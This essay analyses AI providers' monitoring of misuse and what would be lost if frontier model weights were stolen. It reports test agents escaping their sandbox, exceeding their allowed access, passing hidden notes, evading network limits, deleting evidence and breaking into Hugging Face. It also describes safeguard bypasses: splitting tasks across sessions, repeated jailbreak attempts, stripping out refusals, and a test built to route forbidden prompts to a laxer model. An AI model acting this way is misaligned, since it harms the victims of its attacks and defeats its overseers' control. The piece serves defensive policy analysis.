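Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add their components. Suppose someone uses Claude to write working malware, and nobody knows whether they released it. If the impact is scored as zero, multiplying gives a total of zero, while adding still gives a substantial score. Adding is sensible for a company deciding whom to investigate, but the scores then measure how worrying a user looks rather than how much damage they did.

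The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with less effort, though they acknowledge better detection may explain part of the rise.

In principle, better detection could explain the whole rise in the share of caught attackers who are serious. Suppose 200 serious attackers and 800 minor ones misuse Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 40 of the serious ones and 80 of the minor ones, so a third of those caught are serious. In the second half, it gets better at spotting serious attackers and catches 100 of them, along with another 80 minor ones. The serious share rises to 56 per cent, even though the numbers of serious and minor attackers misusing Claude haven't changed.

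The way Guru and colleagues chose the accounts adds to this problem. They studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned, choosing those for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the user's techniques. Someone who asks Claude to run an entire break-in leaves much more detail than someone who asks it to fix a few lines of malware, so the study probably overrepresents heavy users. It also can't include anyone Anthropic failed to catch.

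Guru and colleagues' best reply is that the attackers' requests also changed. In the second half of the year, looking up the user accounts on a system became 8.9 per cent more common and automated data theft 6.2 per cent more common. Developing malware and other tools became 12 per cent less common, and phishing 8.6 per cent less common. Attackers can usually look up accounts and steal data only once they are inside a network, so this looks like a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out. But the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had become better at catching people in the middle of a break-in. The changes are also small next to the jump in risk scores. The most popular techniques hardly changed over the year, and the median user used 16 of them in both halves.

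Another result may be partly circular. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a dangerous user. The 54 users who did it scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all users. But the scoring system gives lateral movement one of its highest weights, so people who do it would tend to score higher whatever else they did. The researchers checked for one kind of circularity by removing technical skill from the score, and the ranking stayed nearly the same. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on technical skill, but not that a higher score means more harm.

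None of these objections affects the simple counts much. If Anthropic read the records correctly, at least 54 people used generally available Claude models to move through networks they had broken into. A biased set of cases can show that something happens, but not how often it happens or whether it is becoming more frequent.

### The most notable cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report is even more selective. Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation.

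In most of the hacking cases in the report, AI carried out or coordinated the attacks directly, but most criminals don't seem to use AI this way. Even among the 832 accounts, which probably overrepresent heavy users, only 6.5 per cent used Claude for lateral movement. Most used it mainly for preparation, such as writing malicious code and making it harder to detect. The accounts are somewhat older than the cases, and habits may have changed since, but most of the difference is probably because Anthropic picked remarkable cases for one publication and a broader set for the other.

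Anthropic also says it found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and no other misuse except in one distillation case. It credits safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful hacking, and those probably helped. Attackers might also have preferred models with fewer restrictions, or Anthropic might have missed some misuse because it didn't keep some customers' conversations with Fable.

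The report's account of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, shows how much a provider can learn when it has records. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole the entire mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

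GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If any could, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until they no longer detected it. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to recognise a piece of malware, because the attackers have to build a new one, but GTG-20006 had automated that step.

Part of this case has independent support. The group tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic was able to add how the group used Claude and what its members were planning.

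### When criminals exaggerate

Even complete records show only what users typed, and users sometimes lie or boast. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that lured Indonesian men to a fake dating service. The scammers used ChatGPT for customer messages, accounts and daily reports, including an estimate of how much more money they could extract from each victim. Their messages implied that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI repeated these figures but said it couldn't verify them.

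Anthropic has the same difficulty. In one extortion case it describes, the attackers claimed that after breaking into an energy company they could control the electric-vehicle chargers in its customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't confirm this.

Such claims can be badly misleading, as the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 shows. Its staff used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they also asked ChatGPT to help find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. An investigator who believed the progress reports would have thought the operation far more successful than it was.

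OpenAI therefore looked for evidence outside its own records. The staff claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet had reported that one such event took place, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news report about the event then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

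On this evidence, OpenAI gave the operation the second-highest rating on an impact scale developed by researchers. The operation was the first it had disrupted to rate that high. The rating seems reasonable, because it relies on public reactions that anyone can look up. OpenAI couldn't corroborate all of the group's other claims, which included that it had tried to spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia.

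OpenAI was also lucky in this case. AI-generated fakes were only a minority of the group's work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the staff were using AI as a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught". If they had written their progress reports without AI, OpenAI might have seen little more than a few fakes.

Companies also choose which operations to write about, and some of those operations bear on their own business. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably Chinese, that spread comments blaming AI data centres, which OpenAI needs in large numbers, for higher electricity bills. OpenAI may well be right about the accounts, and it acknowledges that the wider debate is legitimate. But a reader can't tell from this report alone whether foreign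 accounts were a large or tiny part of the opposition to data centres.

### Google's other sources

Google is less dependent on the records of its own model. It owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins on behalf of the victims. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's investigations and Google's wider research as well as on Gemini. (That month Google also reported an attack on a previously unknown software flaw that it believed someone had developed with AI.)

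Some of Google's most important findings came from these other sources. In one case from its September 2026 report, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a group of AI agents there that collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* says Mandiant's investigators traced the campaign. The attacker assembled the agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions, and the agents' traffic came from the victim's own network addresses.

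The main discovery in Google's November report was a program called exploit_agent, which Google found on a test server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the program compared versions of popular web software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, and attacked sites that hadn't installed it. It could use several AI models, including some that run locally, whose use wouldn't appear in any AI provider's records.

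Google said this was the first time it had identified attackers who fully automated finding and exploiting flaws. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group whose Claude agents searched for flaws in security products around the clock and wrote code to exploit them. The cases differ because that group tested its code on its own copies of the products. Even so, "first" in a threat report is best read as the first case that company has seen.

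### How much the public learns from providers

A fair way to test the argument's first premise would be to take the malicious incidents from a public list of AI incidents and find out who discovered each one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs such a list, but it is hard to use for this. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, is an AI-generated summary and labels for a set of news articles. (It concerns accidents during Anthropic's own tests, so it wouldn't count as malicious use.) News articles often repeat what a company has announced. KJZZ and CNA, for example, both reported OpenAI's findings about the Russian operation in Peru, so counting articles would count one discovery twice. A researcher would have to trace each entry back to whoever first found the misuse.

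The threat reports contain some of this information, because they sometimes say who else knew about a case. In the Cambodian fake law firm case described below, scammers offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. OpenAI learned of a different Cambodian network from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. One account was apparently registered with an email address that also sent phishing messages.

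| Case | What people outside the AI provider knew | What the provider's records added |
|---|---|---|
| Fake law firms | The FBI and at least one impersonated firm issued public warnings | The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages and forge lawyers' credentials |
| Cambodian scam network | WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead | The network used ChatGPT for several kinds of scam |
| Phishing with signs of Chinese intelligence interests | Proofpoint and Volexity had reported on the groups | The attackers used ChatGPT for phishing and scripts |
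| GTG-20006 | Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method | Claude helped rebuild malware that security products detected |
| Russian front in Latin America | News outlets had reported on the school event | A Russian operation claimed to have arranged it |
| exploit_agent | Google found it on an exposed server | Nothing was needed from a provider to find it |

These six cases aren't a representative sample, but they suggest a narrower version of the premise. Outsiders often discover the harm, because victims lose money, security companies find malware and journalists notice odd events. They are much less likely to discover that the people responsible used AI, or what they used it for. Naushad UzZaman of Blackbird.AI, a company that tracks disinformation, gave part of the reason in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. He said there was no reliable way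 to detect AI-generated text, and that tools that claimed to often accused innocent people.

So the premise is strong if "misuse" means using AI in a crime, but considerably weaker if it means the crime itself. It is also weaker for hacking than for propaganda or fraud, because investigators like Mandiant's can sometimes find the attackers' AI tools on the victim's machines.

The public also knows more about the misuse of models whose developers publish reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a series of them, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear constantly in accounts of misuse. This doesn't mean that criminals prefer those models. A developer that investigates little and publishes nothing could have a much worse misuse problem but fewer publicly known cases. Many criminals also split their work between models. In a case that OpenAI reported in February 2026, one Chinese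 user's notes described influence work that relied partly on locally run models.

### Detection without disclosure

A provider can find and stop misuse without ever describing it publicly. Anthropic banned all 832 accounts in its study, as well as others, but Guru and colleagues discuss only one attacker, GTG-1002, individually. They anonymised the data on the rest. Some outsiders may have known about these attackers because Anthropic shares findings privately. Guru and colleagues don't report how many targets received a warning.

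Providers can have good reasons to withhold information. Publishing it may tip off other members of a group, interfere with a police investigation or teach attackers how the provider caught them. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts the October 2026 operations had used, which makes their size harder to judge but also gives the operators less information about which accounts OpenAI found.

Reports can also appear long after the events they describe. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes activity it had disrupted as early as December 2025, so a reader might learn of an attack nine months after Anthropic stopped it. That delay is acceptable if the purpose is to help other companies recognise a method, but it is slow for a threat that calls for immediate precautions.

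If someone ran a stolen model privately, the public would lose less direct warning than the number of bans suggests, because it hears no details about most bans. But victims, governments and other AI companies would also lose the private warnings that providers now give them, and nobody outside the providers can say how many of these warnings there are.

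## What monitoring is lost when stolen weights run on private hardware

In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic lists seven protections against the use of its stronger models for chemical or biological weapons: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty (rewards for people who report weaknesses), threat intelligence, rapid response, and the security of the weights. The first six apply only to the models that Anthropic runs, so they would not stop a thief from misusing a stolen copy.

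The ASL-3 standards that Anthropic described in May 2025 combine safeguards against catastrophic misuse with protection of the weights. Anthropic recognized at the time that someone trying to build a weapon could get lasting help from a model by stealing its weights, but thought this unlikely given the company's safeguards. It has since conceded that its security is insufficient against government-backed hackers with advanced techniques, which makes theft harder to dismiss.

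### What ends at once

The thief's prompts never pass through the developer's machines, so the developer can't record them. One case in the September 2026 report shows what a developer could miss. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic says the group test-fired a guided rocket and that the test appears to have failed, because within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. If they had asked a model on their own computers, only they and anyone who saw the launch would have known about the test.

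Someone who uses both a hosted model and a self-hosted one leaves the provider with only a partial record. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the practice scenario to targets in Taiwan. He also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic could see that he had this other model, but presumably not what he asked it. With a stolen copy of Claude, he would have had little reason to use the hosted version.

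External classifiers also stop working, because they are separate programs that the thief may not have copied and wouldn't have to run. A model can answer questions without them. For example, The Next Web reported that Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million contractor exchanges.

The developer also loses every means of identifying the user. A thief needs no account or payment card, and whatever the thief's users reveal in conversation stays on the thief's machines. One toxin researcher used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports for a national programme and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. Anthropic saw this instruction, whereas people who read the reports would have seen only the vague descriptions.

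Only someone with records of several cases can link them. Anthropic could connect a single grant application to dozens of scientists because they all used the same platform to reach Claude. If the model were stolen, only the person running it could make that connection. Security companies can still link break-ins that use the same malware, but they have nothing to compare when weapons research is at the planning stage.

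A provider can't ban or block a thief who runs stolen weights on private hardware, because there is no account to close. The loss is limited, since people often return soon after a ban, but a ban forces them to rebuild their access, which takes time and may give the provider new evidence. Stopping a thief would require reaching the machines or the people who run them.

A developer can't update the safeguards on a stolen copy either. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned for hacking, Anthropic changed its classifiers to detect the most dangerous attackers and extended its screening of the model's activations to cover their habits. A stolen copy would get neither change, and Anthropic couldn't learn from the thief's new techniques to improve the safeguards on the models it still runs.

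The thief misses out on improvements to the model as well. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that continues, anyone will be able to download a model about as capable as the stolen one within roughly a year of the theft. The misuse would be no easier to see, but at least the public would know that such abilities were widely available. (A thief with enough computing power could train the stolen model further and keep the lead for longer.)

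Courts would lose conversation records that a provider can preserve and a suspect can't edit. When a stolen model runs on private hardware, the suspect holds the only transcripts and can delete them. Prosecutors might still prove a hack from evidence on the victim's computers, or a fraud from the payments. A plan that nobody had carried out yet would be harder to prove, because the conversations might be the best evidence of it.

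Potential victims would lose early warnings. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations as targets of the Russian group GTG-20006, including some that appeared in the group's planning. A provider that reads such a plan can warn an organisation before anyone attacks it, when the organisation's own security staff have nothing to detect yet.

Finally, the public would lose the threat reports. In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence of its platform's possible misuse for biological weapons. It says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before. CBS News noted that the disclosure was possible partly because Anthropic runs Claude on a closed system. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, soon pointed to the case, telling Common Dreams that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons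 of mass destruction". He could cite it only because Anthropic had the records and chose to publish its findings.

### Refusals travel with the weights, but a thief can remove them

A developer trains its model to decline certain requests. This training changes the weights, so a stolen copy would at first refuse the same requests as the original.

Even if the thief didn't remove the model's refusals, they would protect less than they do on a hosted service. Anthropic describes an Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. The safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. A provider can compensate by reviewing activity across sessions, but nobody would do that for a stolen model.

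A thief can also keep trying. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers who get 10 attempts can still bypass safeguards about half the time. If every batch of 10 attempts had the same even chance, independently of the others, 100 attempts would succeed with a probability of

$$1-0.5^{10}\approx 0.999$$

Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much harder to get through than others. But on a hosted service, a long run of failed attempts is itself suspicious and may lead to a ban, while on private hardware it uses only time and electricity.

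More importantly, a thief can remove the model's refusals altogether. People sometimes weaken refusals by accident. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often refuse far fewer harmful requests after further training on a specialist subject. Others remove refusals on purpose. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered in this way. Many are probably variants of one another, so the count is mostly evidence that such models are easy to find.

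When developers publish weights, they plan for malicious users retraining the model to make it more harmful. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, says that users could do this and that a serious risk assessment has to test for it. All the public evidence comes from open-weight models, because no one has published an experiment on stolen frontier weights. But closed models also learn to refuse through training, so the same methods would probably work on them.

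Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may last longer. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) cites studies in which this protection sometimes survived some hostile retraining of language models. Deleting the knowledge after training works less well. A limited amount of extra training can often undo the deletion, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Even careful filtering has limits, because a developer that wants to sell to biologists can't leave out most of biology.

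Removing refusals lets people use abilities the model already has, and retraining may not add much to them. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The biology training used web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats, and separate training used hacking exercises. The model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields.

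This is reassuring about gpt-oss, especially since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It is much less reassuring about stolen frontier weights, because the retrained gpt-oss was limited largely by the original model's limits, and a current frontier model starts out far more capable. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant threat actors but don't meet its new threshold, which a model meets if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

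When a hosted service refuses or blocks a request, the provider can also see that somebody asked and may decide to investigate. The provider loses that chance when a stolen model runs on private hardware, because only the thief sees its refusals.

### The chikungunya case on hosted and stolen weights

Misuse in biological research is hard for other observers to detect in the provider's place, because at the planning stage nobody has been harmed and so nobody has a reason to report it.

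One example is the grant application that proposed changes to chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of fever and severe pain and has no licensed treatment. The changes could have led to better vaccines, but also to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, and investigators then used the link to a military institute to find the platform behind it.

The platform sent its traffic through American infrastructure to hide its origin. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified governments and the other affected AI companies.

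Anthropic learned more by monitoring the activity that followed the operator's return. The developer had written a software test that failed if a forbidden biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude had written much of the code because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic also found that the chikungunya work had gone beyond a proposal. Claude was helping to edit research write-ups, which stressed the functions the altered virus lost rather than any it gained.

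None of this proves that anyone was building a weapon. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, was more certain and spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The published evidence fits Klein's caution better, because Anthropic says the people in its biology cases are working scientists and doesn't claim that they meant harm.

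News coverage could make the threat sound larger than it was. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips described the roughly 35 research efforts Anthropic found in a separate 30-day search as potentially concerning. Anthropic called most of them ordinary civilian science.

Now suppose the same platform had run on a stolen copy of Claude from which somebody had removed the refusals.

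| Step | Who knew in 2026 | Who would know with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist asks for help with the application | The scientist and Anthropic, and the platform's operator if it kept logs | The scientist, and the operator if it kept logs |
| The classifier blocks the request | Anthropic and the scientist | Nobody, because no classifier runs and the scientist gets the help |
| Reviewers notice the military institute | Anthropic | The institute, and any funder who receives the application |
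| Investigators find the other scientists on the platform | Anthropic, then other AI companies and governments | The operator |
| Anthropic bans the accounts and the operator returns | Anthropic and its partners | Nobody, because there are no accounts to ban |
| The research goes beyond a proposal | The laboratory and Anthropic | The laboratory and perhaps its funder |
| Anthropic publishes the case | The public | Nobody outside, unless an insider talks |

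Funders, staff, suppliers and the people who approve experiments would still see some of the research. But in a government programme, most of them probably work for the government or depend on it for money. They may also see nothing wrong. A funder could read a whole grant application and consider it ordinary virology, without knowing or caring whether AI had helped to write it.

The operator used a competitor's model for the requests that Claude refused. With a stolen model that refused nothing, the operator wouldn't need the competitor's model, so a single theft would leave both Anthropic and the competitor without records of the work.

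Governments would probably lose more information than the public. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, so readers of its report learned that such work was happening but not who was doing it. Governments received the findings in May, four months before the public did.

The research continued after the bans, so monitoring did not stop it. In this case, monitoring mainly provided knowledge of the work.

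The public also could not count on noticing misuse after it had caused harm. Public health systems often identify threats only after they have begun to spread, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Chikungunya already circulates naturally, and Anthropic points out that a deliberate release would be hard to tell apart from a natural outbreak. Even if doctors spotted an unusual strain, it would not show them whether an AI model was involved, or which one. Conventional weapons programmes leave more evidence, and governments, United Nations panels and private investigators have traced them from recovered hardware and public sources.

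### The thief's own records

A thief may well keep logs, but the model's developer can't see them. The thief's programmers need logs to fix errors, and a manager might want to know what the staff are using the model for.

Outsiders could get the logs if the police seized the machines, if somebody leaked the logs, or if a member of the group defected. The police could seize the machines only if someone suspected the operator and the machines were in a country whose police were willing to act. Even then, encryption could make the logs unreadable.

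Careless operators leak a lot of information. According to Anthropic, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates exposed the address of a server used to prepare attacks, several access tokens for Telegram bots, and a proxy along with its password. Someone that careless with a stolen model might also leave its logs open to the internet. But the criminals most likely to make such mistakes are probably also the least likely to be able to steal frontier weights.

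Defectors can expose even a well-guarded programme, but most insiders may know too little to be useful. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic cites Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992 and described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. If such a programme used a stolen model today, a junior scientist could leave with transcripts of all their conversations with it, and these might still look like vaccine research.

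### When a thief sells access

A thief might sell access to the model. The thief would then be a provider, with customers, payments and complaints, and investigators could sign up as customers.

This should make secrecy much harder. Suppose each person who knows about the stolen model has a chance *q* of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. Among *n* people, the chance that at least one does so is

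$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each person who knows the secret has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it each year, a team of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year, and a group of a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and criminals who rely on the same service would share a motive to protect it. But the risk still grows with the number of people who know, which is a problem for anyone who needs customers.

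But it helps the public only if customers know what they are using, and in 2026 many people didn't. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed to Claude some requests from customers who thought they were using the companies' own models. McPhillips reports that Moonshot declined to comment to CNN. A thief could likewise sell a stolen model under an invented name. Customers might notice that it was surprisingly good, but they couldn't easily tell that it was stolen.

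The seller can also hide its identity. According to Anthropic, MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic thinks MiniMax created it to collect training data.

Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. If a thief did this, transcripts from the stolen model could spread to many buyers, and one of them might recognise the model or report a crime. Exposure of this kind would be unusual, but it is more plausible than a well-disciplined group publishing its own logs.

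Customers with serious secrets have good reason to avoid resellers. One Moonshot user, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude, so an American company received material the user had meant for a Chinese one. A government with its own stolen copy could avoid that risk.

### Criminals, companies and states

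Criminals would probably be the easiest operators to expose. They make mistakes, fall out with each other and may need customers. Many also need their victims to know about the crime. In one of the suspected ShinyHunters cases, the attackers put stolen data on a public website to pressure a technology company into paying. If such attackers used a stolen model, outsiders would still learn of the extortion, but might not learn that AI had done most of the work.

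A company would more likely use stolen weights to improve its own products. With a stolen copy of Claude, Alibaba could have produced the training data for its distillation campaign on its own machines, and Anthropic would have seen no traffic. Alibaba could also have recorded the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide from users.

Companies have employees who change jobs, and in some countries a court can make a company hand over documents. Companies also sell their products to the public, so outsiders can test a new model for suspicious similarities to an older one. Such tests might expose the copying, but they wouldn't reveal what people did with the new model. The original model's safeguards don't carry over, and Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the copied conversations contain little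 about those subjects.

States, the most likely thieves, would also be the hardest to expose. They don't need to sell access, and they can limit what each employee knows and keep foreign police away from the machines. A state that used the stolen model for weapons research could keep all of the work inside its own laboratories, but one that used it for espionage would have to enter other people's networks, where somebody might notice.

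## What victims of AI-driven attacks can see without the developer

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken into part of its network. Hugging Face had discovered the attack without help from any AI company. The models responsible belonged to OpenAI, which didn't realise this until 20 July.

The attack was an accident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's answers. The three Anthropic incidents described below were also accidents during tests. None of the four was malicious misuse, so they are a poor guide to how criminals or spies behave. But a break-in leaves much the same traces on the victim's machines whether or not anyone intended it, so these incidents can still show what a victim can find out alone.

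### What Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts exposed the break-in by linking several of them. The company then had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Within hours, the agents had built a timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys, which Hugging Face said would usually take days.

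Hugging Face had first tried to do this analysis with leading hosted models. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A victim without the hardware or staff to do that might have been unable to do the analysis.

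Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack. It cited many thousands of actions, carried out from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and the apparent use of a framework built for security research. The replay accompanying Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* contains 17,613 actions over about 108 hours, or one every 22 seconds on average. An ordinary script could keep up that pace for four and a half days, though a person typing commands could not, so the pace alone doesn't prove that a language model was choosing the commands. Commands that changed in response to the results of earlier ones would be better evidence.

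The attacker's methods wouldn't have settled the question either. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new but its techniques as familiar.

Hugging Face couldn't tell which model the attacker had used. It wrote that the model might have been a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that an AI agent was behind the attack but couldn't identify whose agent it was.

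Even this account depended on luck. The agents had taken over an application on an outside cloud service and launched the attack from there. While fighting them off, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that application. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying it reconstructed the agents' actions from those logs and matched them to its own logs. Without the agents' logs, its account would probably have been much less detailed.

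OpenAI had far better records but missed several chances to use them. According to its technical report, agents began leaving each other notes in May on Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to its test machines. An internal team noticed some of these notes, and some forbidden internet access, around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool caught agents scanning the network, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

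| July 2026 | What happened | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | By about the 13th, that it had an intruder | Not that its agents had reached Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | An AI agent was responsible, model unknown | Still not that its agents were involved |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer | No public sign that it suspected OpenAI | That Hugging Face had suffered an attack |
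| 19 | A monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI | Nothing new, as far as the two accounts show | That agents in a hacking test were misbehaving |
| 20 | The companies compared stolen credentials | That its evidence matched OpenAI's | That its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | That OpenAI's models had done it | Which of its models had taken part |

The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack that agents were making on OpenAI's own network, not the one on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on another service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called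 this his favourite detail of the affair.

Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. It's unclear when Hugging Face found that name or whether it recognised the name's importance. A server name identifies a network but not a model, and a thief's server might have a name that nobody would recognise.

Once OpenAI knew where to look, it could learn things from its records that Hugging Face probably couldn't have found out. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to customers, and a more capable unreleased model. It then reported in its technical report that the unreleased model had driven most of the attack, and that one GPT-5.6 agent, for instance, had read ten protected rows of a dataset.

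The agents' coordination was also easier to see from inside OpenAI, whose systems hosted the shared message board they used to organise the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the AI evaluation organisation's staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, examined how the agents used that board. Hugging Face could see the commands that reached its machines but had no direct view of the discussions behind them.

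OpenAI had never intended to release the main model, so even a perfect test for recognising publicly available models would not have identified it. Such a test would also fail to identify a model stolen before its developer released it.

### Why the accident left so much public evidence

Outsiders eventually uncovered much of the attack themselves. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat intelligence team recovered 510 of the 544 files that the agents had left in two public Hugging Face repositories. These included attack tools, command output and stolen files, but covered less than nine hours of the campaign.

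In September, researchers from the start-up Parse, Palisade Research and other groups went much further and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from chains of shortened web links, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Anyone could have followed those links for over two months. Hugging Face confirmed the code matched its own findings, but it hadn't known about that list of links.

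The agents created the links because OpenAI's test machines restricted their internet access. At first they could load web pages but couldn't submit forms or send data in the usual way, so they stored fragments of code in almost a million short links and used other websites to run the code. Someone with a stolen model on private hardware would have an ordinary internet connection and wouldn't need a workaround that left such an elaborate public trail.

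The researchers also found signs that the agents had tried to delete evidence. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody was directing them to keep the operation secret for months, which a spy agency would presumably make a priority.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion fairly quickly by the standards of human investigations, but the agents had already done most of the damage. They got into its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one part of the system to administrator control across several clusters, or groups of linked servers. Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so probably no earlier than Monday 13 July.

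### Break-ins that the victims missed

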